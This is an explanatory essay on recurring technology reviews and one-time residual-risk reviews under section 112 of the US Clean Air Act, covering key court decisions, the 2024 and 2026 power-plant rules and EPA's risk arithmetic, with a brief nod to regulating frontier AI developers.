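# Recurring technology reviews and one-time residual-risk reviews in safety law, and their use for frontier AI

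## Two questions a safety law can ask, and when it asks them

Laws that protect people from dangerous industries usually set standards, which limit what a factory may emit or specify how a company must build and run its equipment. The legislature must tell the regulator how to choose those standards. It can have the regulator ask whether companies match the best current practice in their industry, or whether the remaining risk to the people exposed is low enough. Some laws require both reviews and set a timetable for each. The fullest example is section 112 of the US Clean Air Act, which governs toxic air pollution from industrial plants. Legislators face the same choice when they write rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but that technology changes within months.

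A technology-based standard is a limit based on what good existing practice or equipment can achieve, without first measuring the harm that remains. If the cleanest plants in an industry capture 98 per cent of a toxic gas, the regulator can require the others to do about as well without estimating how many cancers the last 2 per cent will cause. For a risk-based standard, the regulator first decides how much harm, or what probability of harm, is acceptable, then sets a limit to meet that level.

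A technology-based standard will not reveal whether an industry's best plants still endanger the people living nearby. A risk-based standard requires an estimate of harm that scientists may be unable to provide, and it may set a limit that no existing equipment can meet. These are not the only two approaches. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, who sorted American environmental statutes by how they treat risk, put laws that weigh risks against benefits in a separate class.

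A safety law can require either question to be answered once or at regular intervals, and the Clean Air Act contains all four combinations. The choice of timing is easy to confuse with the choice of question, because technology changes and standards based on it seem to need regular updating, while a judgement that something is safe seems final.

| | Once | Repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| **Are you doing what the best now do?** | The permit for a large new plant in a clean-air area | Section 112's technology review, at least every eight years |
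| **Is what remains safe enough?** | Section 112's residual-risk review, within eight years of the first standard | The five-yearly review of the list of chemicals that could cause a deadly accident |

Permit authorities decide what the best available control technology is for each application, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). The standard can therefore change from one applicant to the next, but each plant faces the question only when it applies. The accident list also comes from section 112. Congress added it after the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026), the criteria for listing a chemical are how badly a release would hurt people, how likely a release is and how many people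 it could reach. The list fits its cell imperfectly because its review determines which chemicals are dangerous enough to regulate, not whether plants that follow the rules are safe enough. It does show a legislature requiring a review of risk on a repeating schedule.

### Twenty years of asking only about risk

Congress combined the two questions in section 112 after first trying the risk question alone. The original section, from the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, covered hazardous air pollutants, then defined as those that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged could be expected to increase deaths or serious illness. EPA had to list these pollutants one by one. After listing a pollutant, it had six months to propose an emission standard and six more to make it final. The standard had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", and the sentence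 setting that requirement did not mention cost or technical feasibility. Existing plants then had 90 days to comply, although EPA could give them up to two years.

Congress intended the section to be severe. Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985) traces it to a Senate bill that would have banned emissions of these pollutants unless EPA could show that a particular departure from the ban was harmless. The Nixon administration wanted the provision deleted, but House and Senate negotiators kept it and replaced the ban with the "ample margin" wording. The Senate committee had expected the section to cover only a few substances, and named asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium as candidates.

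Between 1970 and 1990, EPA listed only eight pollutants (asbestos, benzene, beryllium, coke oven emissions, inorganic arsenic, mercury, radionuclides and vinyl chloride) and finished standards for all of them except coke oven emissions. Those standards applied only to certain sources of each pollutant. By the mid-1980s, EPA was studying thirty-seven "priority" pollutants, including benzene. Graham collected estimates of annual cancer cases for that group, which ranged from several hundred to several thousand.

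Carcinogens caused most of the difficulty. Many poisons have a threshold dose below which they do no harm, and a regulator can set a limit some way below it. EPA assumed that carcinogens have no such threshold, so any exposure adds some risk. Read literally, a required margin of safety would then mean a limit of zero, which a plant could meet only by closing. In 1979 EPA concluded that requiring zero emissions of such pollutants would end activities including coal and nuclear power, steelmaking and oil refining.

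Graham argued that this design, more than any laziness at EPA, explained the lack of results. Once EPA listed a pollutant, it had only a short time to issue a very strict rule, so officials put off listing and kept asking for better science first. Wichers and colleagues add that EPA expected a lawsuit over every strict standard and commissioned more elaborate studies in preparation, which made the six-month deadlines even harder to meet. Environmental groups saw the same record as plain delay. The design explanation seems better because, as Wichers and colleagues point out, administrators of both parties failed to make the section work. It also implies that a stricter test need not give more protection, since this provision was among the strictest in the Act on paper but produced no limit for most toxic pollutants.

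### The Vinyl Chloride decision

When EPA did regulate a carcinogen, it avoided the problem by asking instead what control technology could achieve. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, is a strong carcinogen. In 1975 EPA told the public that it could read its duty in two ways. It could ban all emissions, which might close an entire industry to remove a risk "of unknown dimensions". Or, if a ban would close an industry at a cost grossly out of proportion to the benefit, it could require the lowest emissions achievable with the best available control technology. EPA chose the second reading, and its 1976 standard was meant to cut emissions by 95 per cent.

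EPA had estimated that uncontrolled plants caused between fewer than one and twenty cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. A 95 per cent cut would lower the top of that range to about one. EPA never said whether one cancer a year was acceptable, or how the figure related to an ample margin of safety.

The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued, and settled when EPA promised to go further. In 1977 EPA proposed tightening a limit of 10 parts per million to 5, with zero as an eventual goal. It took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in January 1985, saying that parts of it cost too much and that no technology had been shown to do consistently better than the existing standard required. Another group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, challenged the withdrawal.

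The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court that reviews EPA's national emission standards. In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), generally called the Vinyl Chloride decision, all eleven judges on the case unanimously rejected both sides' readings of the law.

The Council argued that where science cannot identify a safe level, the only lawful limit is zero. The judges answered that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. They thought a phrase like "margin of safety" made sense only if Congress expected the regulator to use judgement under uncertainty. Congress had also considered an outright ban in 1970 and dropped it. The judges found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to shut down whole industries without any member mentioning it.

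The court also rejected EPA's position. At the hearing, the judges asked EPA's lawyer whether the agency could set a limit of 99 parts per million for a pollutant known to cause harm at 100, if 99 were the lowest feasible level. The lawyer said that it could, if going lower would cost far too much for the benefit. This left the judges in no doubt that EPA had substituted feasibility for health, since people would almost certainly still be harmed at 99.

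The court therefore required EPA to set limits in two steps. EPA must first decide what level of emissions is "safe", in the sense of an acceptable risk, based on health alone, without considering cost or feasibility. If no level is acceptable, the limit is zero. EPA may consider technology and its cost only in the second step, when it decides how much further to go to provide the ample margin. The judges declined to say how much risk is acceptable. EPA supplied numbers for this in a 1989 rule on benzene, and Congress later wrote that rule's two-step test into the Act.

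After the decision, EPA no longer had to choose between requiring zero emissions and accepting whatever level industry could achieve. But the decision did little to speed up regulation. EPA still had to list each pollutant and defend a finding about acceptable risk before any plant had to install controls, and these steps had held up the programme since 1970.

### Technology first, risk second

In 1990 Congress changed the order of work. First, it listed 189 pollutants in the statute itself instead of leaving the listing decision to EPA. The U.S. Code now defines a hazardous air pollutant as any pollutant on that list. EPA can still amend the list, but the Congressional Research Service counts only four removals and one addition since 1990.

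Congress also changed what a standard applies to. Instead of writing one rule for benzene and another for arsenic, EPA now writes a rule for each source category, a group of similar industrial facilities such as petroleum refineries or steel mills. Each rule covers the listed pollutants that those facilities emit. This suits a technology-based standard because similar facilities can be compared and can use similar equipment. The first standard for a category of large emitters must require the greatest reduction that EPA considers achievable, and it must be at least as strict as a minimum calculated from the performance of the best facilities. EPA does not have to show how many people the emissions harm before it acts. Congress required standards for forty source categories within two years and for all the rest within ten, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

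Two years into the new system, Wichers and colleagues doubted that it would be any more effective than the old one. EPA has since issued standards for more than a hundred source categories, so they were too pessimistic, at least about how many standards the system would produce.

Risk review remained as a second step. A 1989 Senate committee report described the power to set health-based standards as one to keep, in modified form, for "especially serious pollution problems". Once a technology-based standard is in force, EPA must assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains when everyone complies. If the standard does not provide an ample margin of safety, EPA must add protection. This residual-risk review covers the standards for major sources, which are plants that emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several together. Smaller plants can come under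 a looser kind of technology-based standard, for which EPA does not have to review residual risk.

Even this duty was conditional. Congress ordered EPA to report to it on the risks that the new standards would leave, with recommendations, and the residual-risk provision begins "If Congress does not act on any recommendation". Legislators were in effect postponing the hardest decision. They knew that technology-based standards might leave some people at high risk but had not agreed on what to do about it, so they left themselves a chance to legislate later and provided that the old "ample margin" test would apply if they did not. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008) records that EPA delivered the report in 1999. Congress wrote no replacement, so the old test became the law in practice. The earliest review in the status table of EPA's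 *Risk and Technology Review of the National Emissions Standards* dates from April 2005 and concerns coke ovens, the only source on the original list that still had no standard in 1990.

Beside the single look at risk, Congress set a technology review that recurs. At least every eight years EPA must re-examine each standard and revise it "as necessary", taking into account "developments in practices, processes, and control technologies". For an imaginary source category, say forty large plants that recycle used solvents, the two duties give this calendar:

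- **Year 0:** EPA issues the first standard, based on what the best-performing plants achieve.
- **By year 8:** EPA completes the residual-risk review and the first technology review. In practice it does both in one proceeding.
- **By year 16:** EPA completes the second technology review.
- **By year 24:** EPA completes the third technology review, and so on every eight years for as long as the standard lasts.

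These are deadlines, so EPA may act sooner, but it has also acted much later. It issued the first standard for makers of synthetic organic chemicals in 1994 and finished the combined review 12 years later, in December 2006.

No further risk review is scheduled after year 8. If toxicologists found in year 11 that one of the recyclers' solvents was ten times as potent a carcinogen as previously thought, the next scheduled review would still be five years away, and the factor Congress told EPA to consider in that review is progress in control technology.

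## The starting standard and the recurring technology review

Congress gave EPA less freedom in setting the first standard for a source category than in the technology reviews that later adjust it. EPA calls the first standard for large emitters MACT (maximum achievable control technology). EPA must calculate a minimum level of strictness for this standard, called the floor, and may not set a weaker limit.

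### How EPA sets the floor

For existing plants, the floor is the average emission level of the best-performing 12 per cent of those for which EPA has emissions data. In a category with fewer than 30 plants, EPA averages the best five instead. New plants have a stricter floor, which is the emission level of the best-controlled similar plant already running.

EPA calculates the floor separately for each pollutant, so the plants with the lowest mercury emissions may not be the ones with the lowest arsenic emissions. The D.C. Circuit held in 2000, and again in 2008, that EPA cannot consider cost at this stage. Some plants already operate at the floor level, which makes the rule less harsh than it sounds. After setting the floor, EPA can go "beyond the floor" and require larger cuts, but only after weighing cost, energy use and any side effects on health and the environment.

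Imagine fifty plants of equal size that emit the same toxic metal. The cleanest 12 per cent (six plants) emit 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 tons a year. The other forty-four emit 7 to 40 tons each.

| Limit | How EPA arrives at it | Tons a year | Plants already meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for existing plants | (2 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 6) ÷ 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Floor for new plants | Emissions of the cleanest plant | 2 | 1 |
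| A possible stricter limit for existing plants | EPA's judgement, after weighing cost | 3 | 2 |

The 4-ton floor requires forty-six plants to cut their emissions, including two of the six whose results went into the average. The dirtiest plant must cut its emissions by 90 per cent.

EPA must consider cost before tightening the limit from 4 tons a year to 3. If plants cut emissions no further than they must, forty-eight of them will emit 4 tons a year once the floor applies, and the stricter limit would remove one more ton a year from each. If the extra equipment costs each plant $500,000 a year, the reduction costs $500,000 per ton, and EPA must decide whether that is reasonable.

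In a category of only twenty plants with the same leaders, EPA would average the best five and get a floor of 3.6 tons. Those five plants are a quarter of the industry, so the floor in a small category reflects a larger share of the industry than the floor in a large one. This difference would matter for any floor set for AI developers.

EPA has more discretion in real categories than this arithmetic suggests. In a 2022 rule on industrial boilers, EPA made a limit on hydrogen chloride 100 times stricter using the same data as before, because it picked a different boiler as the best performer. The example comes from *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), in which the D.C. Circuit also had to decide how old the data behind a floor may be.

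EPA had calculated thirty-four boiler limits using a dataset from 2013 or earlier, although it held newer figures that would have made some of them stricter. Environmental groups argued that EPA must use all the emissions information it has. The judges thought this would keep EPA from ever finishing, since one boiler owner could send in new readings the day before publication and force it to start again. They upheld the use of the old dataset, even though many of the limits were weaker than the ones they replaced. They did not allow EPA to drop individual data points at will, and they did not decide what other restrictions the Act places on its choice of data.

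The sugar company won on a different point, which affects every later revision. In 2016 it began building a $65 million boiler that met the strictest limits at the time. EPA's 2022 rule treated every boiler built after June 2010 as "new", so this one would have needed a refit costing tens of millions to meet limits that EPA first proposed in 2020. The judges held that the cutoff date between new and existing plants changes each time EPA proposes a revised standard. Plants built before the proposal count as existing, and EPA may give them up to three years to meet the easier limit, while plants built afterwards must normally meet the harder limit at once. This spares owners from rebuilding recent plants to match each new best performer, and it puts the strictest demands on plants whose designers can still allow for them.

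### What EPA does in a technology review

Congress gave EPA one sentence of instruction for the review and no procedure, so the steps come from the agency's practice. EPA first collects data. It can require plant owners to keep records, install monitors, take samples and provide other information. In February 2011, before its review of pulp mills, it asked paper manufacturers for an updated inventory of their emission sources and details of their combustion equipment and control devices. Every manufacturer replied, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion on that review, *Louisiana Environmental Action Network v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Pillard, 2020). For power plants, EPA can use the emission readings that operators already submit to show compliance.

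EPA then looks for "developments in practices, processes, and control technologies" since it set the standard or last reviewed it. A development does not have to be an invention. EPA's latest decision on coal-fired power plants, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), acknowledged that electrostatic precipitators and fabric filters, the two main devices for catching dust, had become cheaper and better than the agency had estimated in 2012. Commenters also counted better ways of monitoring precipitators and more durable material for filter bags as developments. For plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, EPA had relied in 2024 on better powders for capturing mercury and improved operating methods.

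Sometimes EPA finds no developments that qualify. In its 2006 review of synthetic organic chemical makers, it considered "leakless" components but objected to the cost of replacing existing ones. It concluded that there had been no significant developments since the first standard in 1994.

If there is a development, EPA estimates what a tighter limit would cost per ton of pollution removed and compares that cost with those in its earlier decisions. It may also consider total capital cost, yearly cost and cost as a share of the industry's revenue. The figures below come from EPA's 2026 decision and the public comments it describes. Most are from technology reviews. "Metals" means toxic metals other than mercury.

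| Industry and year of decision | Cost of the tighter control | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pulp and paper, 2012 | $1,000 per ton of toxic pollutants | Rejected |
| Shipbuilding, 2011 | $43,000 per ton of formaldehyde | Rejected |
| Iron and steel, 2020 | $7 million per ton of metals | Rejected |
| Petroleum refining, 2015 | $10 million per ton of metals | Rejected |
| Taconite iron ore, 2020 | $16 million per ton of metals | Rejected |
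| Coal-fired power, 2024 | $10.5 million per ton of metals | Accepted |
| Coal-fired power, 2026 | $11.1 million per ton of metals | Rejected |
| Mercury controls in earlier rules | Up to about $64 million per ton of mercury | Accepted |

EPA has rejected a control that cost $1,000 a ton and accepted others that cost tens of millions of dollars a ton. It says that it has no fixed threshold, and that the cost it accepted for mercury is no guide to what it should accept for other metals. Some variation makes sense, because a ton of one pollutant can do far more harm than a ton of another. But this means that a test supposedly based only on technology and cost already includes a judgement about harm, which EPA makes informally by choosing which earlier rules to use for comparison.

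After weighing these factors, EPA publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule. Opponents then have 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit.

### What "revise as necessary" requires

Suppose that eight years after the first standard, all fifty plants in the example emit 4 tons or less, and the best six emit 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 tons. If EPA had to recalculate the floor, the new floor would be 2 tons, and EPA would have to impose it whatever it cost. Eight years after that, the cleanest plants would set another floor, and the standard would keep tightening for as long as some plants outperformed the rest.

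Environmental groups argued for a full recalculation in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), where they also contested EPA's view of acceptable risk. The D.C. Circuit did not think an instruction to "review, and revise as necessary" could reasonably mean starting from scratch. The judges added that the groups had named no innovation since 1994 that EPA had missed.

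The judges had more trouble with cost. EPA had rejected leakless components because of cost, and the court's own earlier rulings barred considering cost in setting the floor. This raised the question of whether EPA, if it had wrongly considered cost in setting the original floor, was repeating the mistake by reaffirming the standard. The judges avoided that question. EPA had found no significant developments and the groups had not disputed that finding, which was enough to satisfy the core of the duty.

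*Association of Battery Recyclers v. EPA* (2013) went further, and EPA cites it as authority both for leaving the old floors alone and for considering cost when deciding whether to revise. In *National Association for Surface Finishing v. EPA* (2015), the court again had to decide whether EPA must ignore existing limits and proceed as if writing the first standard. Pillard later summarised the ruling as allowing EPA to respond to developments by adjusting existing limits without recalculating the floors.

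These decisions make the technology review much weaker than the first standard. Even if the best plants have become much cleaner than the rest by the time of a review, EPA decides how much of the gap the others must close. The advantage is that EPA can make a modest improvement without rebuilding the whole standard, and a company that invests in cleaner equipment does not automatically create a costly new obligation for the rest of its industry.

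The duty is stricter if the old standard left a pollutant out. More than a hundred pulp-mill combustion sources in the United States together emit over 23 million pounds of listed pollutants a year. EPA's 2001 standard limited only some of those pollutants, and nobody challenged it at the time. Environmental groups petitioned EPA in 2009 to fill the gaps, and more than a decade later it had not replied. In 2015 they sued over the overdue reviews, and a court ordered EPA to finish by October 2017. EPA met the deadline but reviewed only the existing limits. It agreed that it had to regulate the missing pollutants at some point but argued that the review did not require it to do so then.

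Pillard, writing for two of the three judges, disagreed. An emission standard under section 112 must cover every listed pollutant that the category emits, so she concluded that adding the missing limits is a "necessary" revision. EPA had argued that only advances in practices or technology could make a revision necessary, because Congress mentioned those in brackets after the word. Pillard compared the provision to a head teacher's request that a colleague revise lesson plans "as necessary", taking into account the available textbooks. The colleague would still have to follow the required curriculum. Similarly, EPA must consider advances, but they are not the only reason to revise a standard.

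She also pointed out that this is the only recurring review of emission standards in the Act. If EPA could leave the gaps alone during this review, it would never face a scheduled requirement to fill them. The court ordered EPA to add the missing limits and left the 2017 rule in force to preserve the protection it gave.

EPA must do the original floor calculation for those limits, without considering cost. So, somewhat oddly, a plant may face a strict new floor for a pollutant that EPA overlooked in 2001, while its limit for a pollutant that EPA did regulate that year changes only if EPA thinks the improvement is worth the cost.

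Judge Sentelle dissented. He thought that "review" and "revise" more naturally refer to something that exists than to something that should exist. But his main reason was that the wording was ambiguous, and judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. He said he might have agreed with the majority had he been free to choose the better reading. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that deference, and the D.C. Circuit applied the change in the boiler case the same year. Judges must now decide for themselves what "necessary" means, which makes it harder for EPA to win the current dispute over power plants merely by showing that its view is reasonable.

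### The power-plant limits of 2024

That dispute concerns the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which EPA issued in 2012 for coal- and oil-fired power plants. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, EPA completed both the risk review and the technology review. It found that the 2012 standards already provided an ample margin of safety and that no development in technology offered further reductions at a reasonable cost.

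The Biden administration reopened the technology review and kept the risk finding. In May 2024 EPA made three changes.

| Requirement | 2012 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filterable dust from existing coal-fired units | 0.030 pounds per million British thermal units | 0.010 pounds |
| Mercury from existing lignite-fired units | 4.0 pounds per trillion British thermal units | 1.2 pounds |
| How operators show compliance with the dust limit | Quarterly tests, or either of two kinds of continuous monitoring | Continuous measurement of the dust itself |

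A British thermal unit is a measure of heat, here the heat in the fuel the plant burns. EPA limits dust because toxic metals such as arsenic, lead and nickel mostly leave the chimney in it, so one limit can control them all.

The median coal-fired unit in EPA's data emitted 0.004 pounds of dust, less than half the 2024 rule's new limit, and commenters calculated from EPA's analysis that at least 93 per cent of the industry already met that limit. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, describes EPA's aim as using proven technology to cut emissions at a minority of much dirtier plants to the level of the rest. The reasoning behind the floor is similar, but EPA had to defend the new limit as a matter of judgement and cost.

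EPA acknowledged that the cost by the usual measure, $10.5 million per ton of metals, was well above figures it had rejected for other industries. It said it treated power plants differently because the industry was far larger than the others, it had large revenues, and only a few of its plants would have to pay.

### The 2026 repeal

EPA signed the repeal on 19 February 2026 and published it five days later. It took effect on 27 April, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA repeals stricter Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2026). EPA reversed all three changes and restored the 2012 requirements with minor technical amendments.

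On dust, EPA recalculated the cost and found that it had barely changed. Thirty-seven generating units would have had to upgrade, at a total of $93.7 million a year, to remove 8.4 tons of metals and 2,567 tons of dust. That comes to $11.1 million per ton of metals, or about $36,500 per ton of dust. But EPA changed its view of whether this cost was acceptable. It now argues that the size of the power industry is irrelevant, because a cost per ton already accounts for size. It also says the figure for metals is roughly ten times higher than any it had accepted before for those pollutants.

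Opponents preferred to compare the cost per ton of dust, and pointed out that EPA had accepted a higher figure for ferroalloy makers. EPA answered that section 112 exists to control toxic pollutants, so the cost of removing the metals matters more than the cost of removing the dust that carries them. That reply is fair, but the cost of the same equipment at the same plants looks ordinary or extravagant depending on whether it is measured per ton of dust or per ton of metals.

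EPA repealed the mercury limit for lignite for a different reason. It decided that it had never shown the limit to be achievable. Eleven of the twelve lignite facilities had reported emissions well above the limit, and EPA had relied mainly on two units at a single facility in Texas, which use a type of boiler that captures mercury more easily than conventional designs. Lignite also varies in its mercury content, and one plant with especially mercury-rich coal would have had to capture about 96 per cent of the mercury. Opponents of the repeal answered that filters capable of this exist, and that lignite plants produce a disproportionate share of mercury emissions. On EPA's evidence, the 2024 limit does look thinly supported, because a regulator that bases a limit for a whole group on two good performers needs to show that the others can match them.

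EPA stopped requiring continuous measurement because periodic tests cost less and it had no record of plants breaking the dust limit. Commenters had pointed out that continuous monitors give 35,040 readings a year for each unit, compared with a handful of tests. They argued that plants could use the readings to catch faults early, and that neighbours and regulators could check compliance for themselves. Later reviews also depend on knowing how well the best plants perform, and EPA learns less about that from four tests a year than it would from continuous readings.

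EPA expects the repeal to save companies $670 million between 2028 and 2037. It also expects mercury emissions in 2030 to be about 1,400 pounds, or 23 per cent, higher than they would have been without the repeal. Hart-Curran notes that EPA cited uncertainty and put no monetary value on any of the health effects. In 2024, EPA had valued the rule's health benefits at $260 million and its climate benefits at $130 million, against compliance costs of $790 million, but had not put a figure on the benefits of removing the toxic metals. So even in 2024, the rule's costs exceeded the benefits that EPA could value in money. The case for the rule depended on the benefits that EPA could not value, or on the view that a technology review need not pass a cost-benefit test.

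### Can a revision be "necessary" when the risk is already low?

EPA gave a second reason for repealing the dust limit, which it said would be enough on its own. In the 2020 risk review, the highest estimate of maximum individual risk (the lifetime cancer risk of the person most exposed to a facility's emissions) from coal-fired plants' metals was 0.3 in a million. Section 112 treats one in a million as a goal. EPA now holds that once the risk is below that level, a revision is "necessary" only if its cost is towards the lower end of what EPA has accepted in the past.

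EPA's argument starts from the word "necessary." Congress mentioned neither health risk nor cost in its instruction for the technology review, yet the courts have let EPA consider cost. *Louisiana Environmental Action Network* established that developments in technology are not the only relevant factor. Because the purpose of section 112 is to protect health, EPA finds it strange to ignore a health finding already in its files. EPA also cites *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a case about whether to regulate power plants at all. In that case, the Supreme Court read "appropriate and necessary" to require attention to cost, and described without objection how EPA had considered health risks under the same phrase.

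The opposing reading relies on the structure of the law, in which Congress put the risk question in one review and told EPA to consider developments in the other. EPA itself took this view in 2024, when it called the two reviews independent and said that an ample margin of safety would not by itself make a revision unnecessary. Commenters on the repeal argued that EPA could not cancel a technology-based limit for failing to produce a "meaningful" reduction in risk. They also wanted EPA to explain why the 2012 limits were still adequate when equipment had become cheaper and better over more than a decade. EPA replied that a technology review does not oblige it to choose the greatest achievable reduction, a position consistent with the decisions on recalculating floors.

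The two sides disagree only about whether a low risk estimate can rule out a control whose cost EPA would otherwise accept. EPA accepts that it must carry out technology reviews even in low-risk industries, and that cheap improvements there can still be necessary. In 2024 it argued that the law does not require it to consider risk, but it did not claim that the law forbids this, and it acknowledged having considered risk in some earlier reviews.

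EPA has a respectable case on the wording alone, and Pillard's opinion in a case that environmental groups won gives it some support. But Pillard used the open-ended wording to enforce a requirement found elsewhere in section 112, that standards cover every pollutant. EPA is using it to apply a test that Congress placed in a separate review with its own deadline. That is a bigger step, and the details of EPA's approach make its case look less secure.

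EPA says that risk should count only from the second technology review onward, because the first takes place alongside the risk review and considering risk in both would be duplicative. But it also told commenters that neither the 2024 rule nor the repeal was a new technology review. Both re-examined the first review, from 2020, and the next is not due until 2028. EPA does not make clear why an approach meant for later reviews should govern a re-examination of the first.

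Another is the choice of which plants to count. The 2020 assessment put the maximum individual risk for the whole source category at 9 in a million, above the goal of one in a million. EPA gets below that goal by considering coal-fired plants separately from oil-fired ones. This is defensible here, because the dust limit applied only to coal-fired plants. But EPA could often reach a low figure by dividing a category finely enough.

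Under this approach, a low risk estimate makes a revision harder to justify, but a high one doesn't make it easier, because EPA then applies only its ordinary cost test. The estimate may also be many years old, because section 112 schedules no second risk review. If EPA's reading prevails, a single finding that an industry is safe could hold back technology reviews for decades, even after better science would have changed the finding.

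The lawsuit already under way in February 2026 did not address this question. In April 2025 President Trump exempted many plants from the 2024 rule for the two years ending in July 2029, and environmental groups sued over the exemptions in the federal district court in Washington. Mealey's *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (2026) reports that the government told the court the case was moot because of the repeal and asked it to dismiss the suit.

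Challenges to the repeal itself had to be filed in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, a deadline that passed in late April 2026. In March, Hart-Curran wrote that challengers could argue that EPA considered no limit between the 2012 and 2024 levels, although most plants already met the stricter 2024 level, and that it did not properly explain why it had stopped valuing the health effects. The court might not settle what "necessary" means, even if a petition succeeds. EPA presented cost and risk as separate grounds, so judges who accept the cost argument could uphold the repeal of the dust limit without deciding whether an old finding of low risk belongs in a technology review.

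## The one-time residual-risk review

EPA took its estimate of the cancer risk from coal-fired power plants' metals, 0.3 in a million, from its 2020 residual-risk review. The arithmetic in such a review is short, and most of the difficulty lies in the inputs and in deciding what to do with the result.

### From emissions to a lifetime risk

EPA starts with an inventory of what each plant emits and from which points on the site. For the 2006 review of synthetic organic chemical makers, EPA approved a questionnaire and the industry's trade association collected the answers. A dispersion model, which simulates how gases spread through the air, combines the inventory with local weather records. It calculates the average concentration of each pollutant at points around the plant, typically out to 50 kilometres. EPA then uses census data to see how many people live near each point.

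EPA then assumes that people breathe the concentration at their address 24 hours a day for 70 years. Real people go to work and move house, so EPA describes the result as an upper bound that the true risk is unlikely to exceed.

The last input is the pollutant's potency. EPA expresses it as a unit risk, the added lifetime chance of cancer from breathing one microgram of the pollutant per cubic metre of air for a whole lifetime. EPA's *Benzene* (1988), a database entry whose cancer section the agency last revised in 2000, gives a range of 2.2 to 7.8 in a million. Suppose a plant adds 5 micrograms of benzene per cubic metre to the air at the worst-affected house. At the top of the range, the maximum individual risk is:

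5 × 7.8 in a million = 39 in a million

If a million people breathed that air for 70 years, about 39 of them would get cancer because of it. The bottom of the range gives 11, and the World Health Organization's unit risk of 6 in a million, listed in *Regulations and Advisories*, gives 30. If the plant emits other carcinogens too, EPA adds their risks to the total.

Maximum individual risk says nothing about how many other people face some risk. EPA therefore also counts the people at each level of risk and estimates how many cancers to expect among them. For an imaginary plant with 39 in a million at the nearest houses, the count might look like this:

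| Benzene from the plant (micrograms per cubic metre) | People exposed | Lifetime risk to each | Cancers expected in 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 39 in a million | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 3.9 in a million | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 0.39 in a million | 0.39 |

The total is just under half a cancer in 70 years, or about one every 150 years. More than four-fifths of it falls on the million people with the smallest individual risk, because there are so many of them. EPA's real estimates can show the same pattern. In 1989, EPA calculated the effect of its new standard for plants that recover benzene and other by-products from coke-making. Under that standard, the roughly 100 people at highest risk would suffer one cancer every 5,000 years, and the 70 million people at lowest risk would suffer one every 25 years. A regulator that looked only at the number of cancers would have little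 reason to help the 100 people at highest risk, while one that looked only at maximum individual risk could overlook most of the cancers.

For illnesses other than cancer, EPA estimates a reference concentration that people can breathe every day for life without appreciable risk. It divides the actual concentration by the reference concentration to get a hazard quotient, and doesn't expect harm if the quotient is 1 or less. Benzene's reference concentration is 30 micrograms per cubic metre, so the imaginary plant has a quotient of about 0.17.

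EPA derived the benzene value from a study of 44 exposed workers, who had fewer of one type of white blood cell than 44 unexposed workers. It took an exposure at the low end of the effect, converted it to a continuous exposure of 8,200 micrograms per cubic metre, and divided that by 300 to allow for sensitive people, longer exposures and gaps in the data. If a plant emits several pollutants that damage the same organ, EPA adds their quotients to get a hazard index for that organ.

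EPA also compares short emission peaks with separate limits for brief exposure. The lowest one-hour guideline for benzene in *Regulations and Advisories* is 52 parts per million, roughly 166,000 micrograms per cubic metre. A plant that adds an average of 5 micrograms per cubic metre would have to add about 33,000 times that amount for an hour to reach it.

### The two-step test

These figures don't determine how much risk is too much, and the Vinyl Chloride decision had left that judgement to EPA. In July 1988 EPA proposed four ways to decide, and applied each to several sources of benzene. The first was to weigh all the health evidence case by case. The other three each used a single cut-off: one cancer case a year nationwide, a maximum individual risk of 100 in a million, or a maximum individual risk of 1 in a million. Most commenters wanted either the case-by-case approach or the 1-in-a-million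 limit.

The final rule of September 1989 borrowed from all four. In the first step, EPA decides, without considering cost or feasibility, whether the risk is acceptable. EPA presumes that a maximum individual risk of up to about 100 in a million is acceptable, but it called this a benchmark and not "a rigid line". It also weighs the expected number of cancers, the number of people at each level of risk, illnesses other than cancer, the strength of the scientific evidence and the uncertainty in the estimates. It may therefore reject a risk below 100 in a million or accept one somewhat above it. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must tighten the standard until the risk is acceptable, whatever the cost.

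In the second step, EPA decides whether an ample margin of safety requires a stricter limit than the level it found acceptable in the first step. It reviews the health evidence again, and this time it may also consider cost, economic effects and technical feasibility. The aim is to bring as many people as possible to a risk of about 1 in a million or less. EPA cannot set the final limit above the level from the first step.

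The imaginary benzene plant would probably pass the first step at 39 in a million. But 20,200 people around it have risks above 1 in a million, so in the second step EPA would look for affordable ways to lower them.

EPA's defence of the 100-in-a-million figure was rather weak. It had surveyed everyday risks and found lifetime risks of death ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. It pointed out that 100 in a million fell within that range and below many common risks, but almost any limit would have fallen within such a wide range. EPA also said that the figure matched many of its earlier decisions. That is a better reason, but EPA acknowledged that some of its recent decisions under section 112 had taken cost into account, so a number meant to reflect health alone may partly reflect the cost of past controls.

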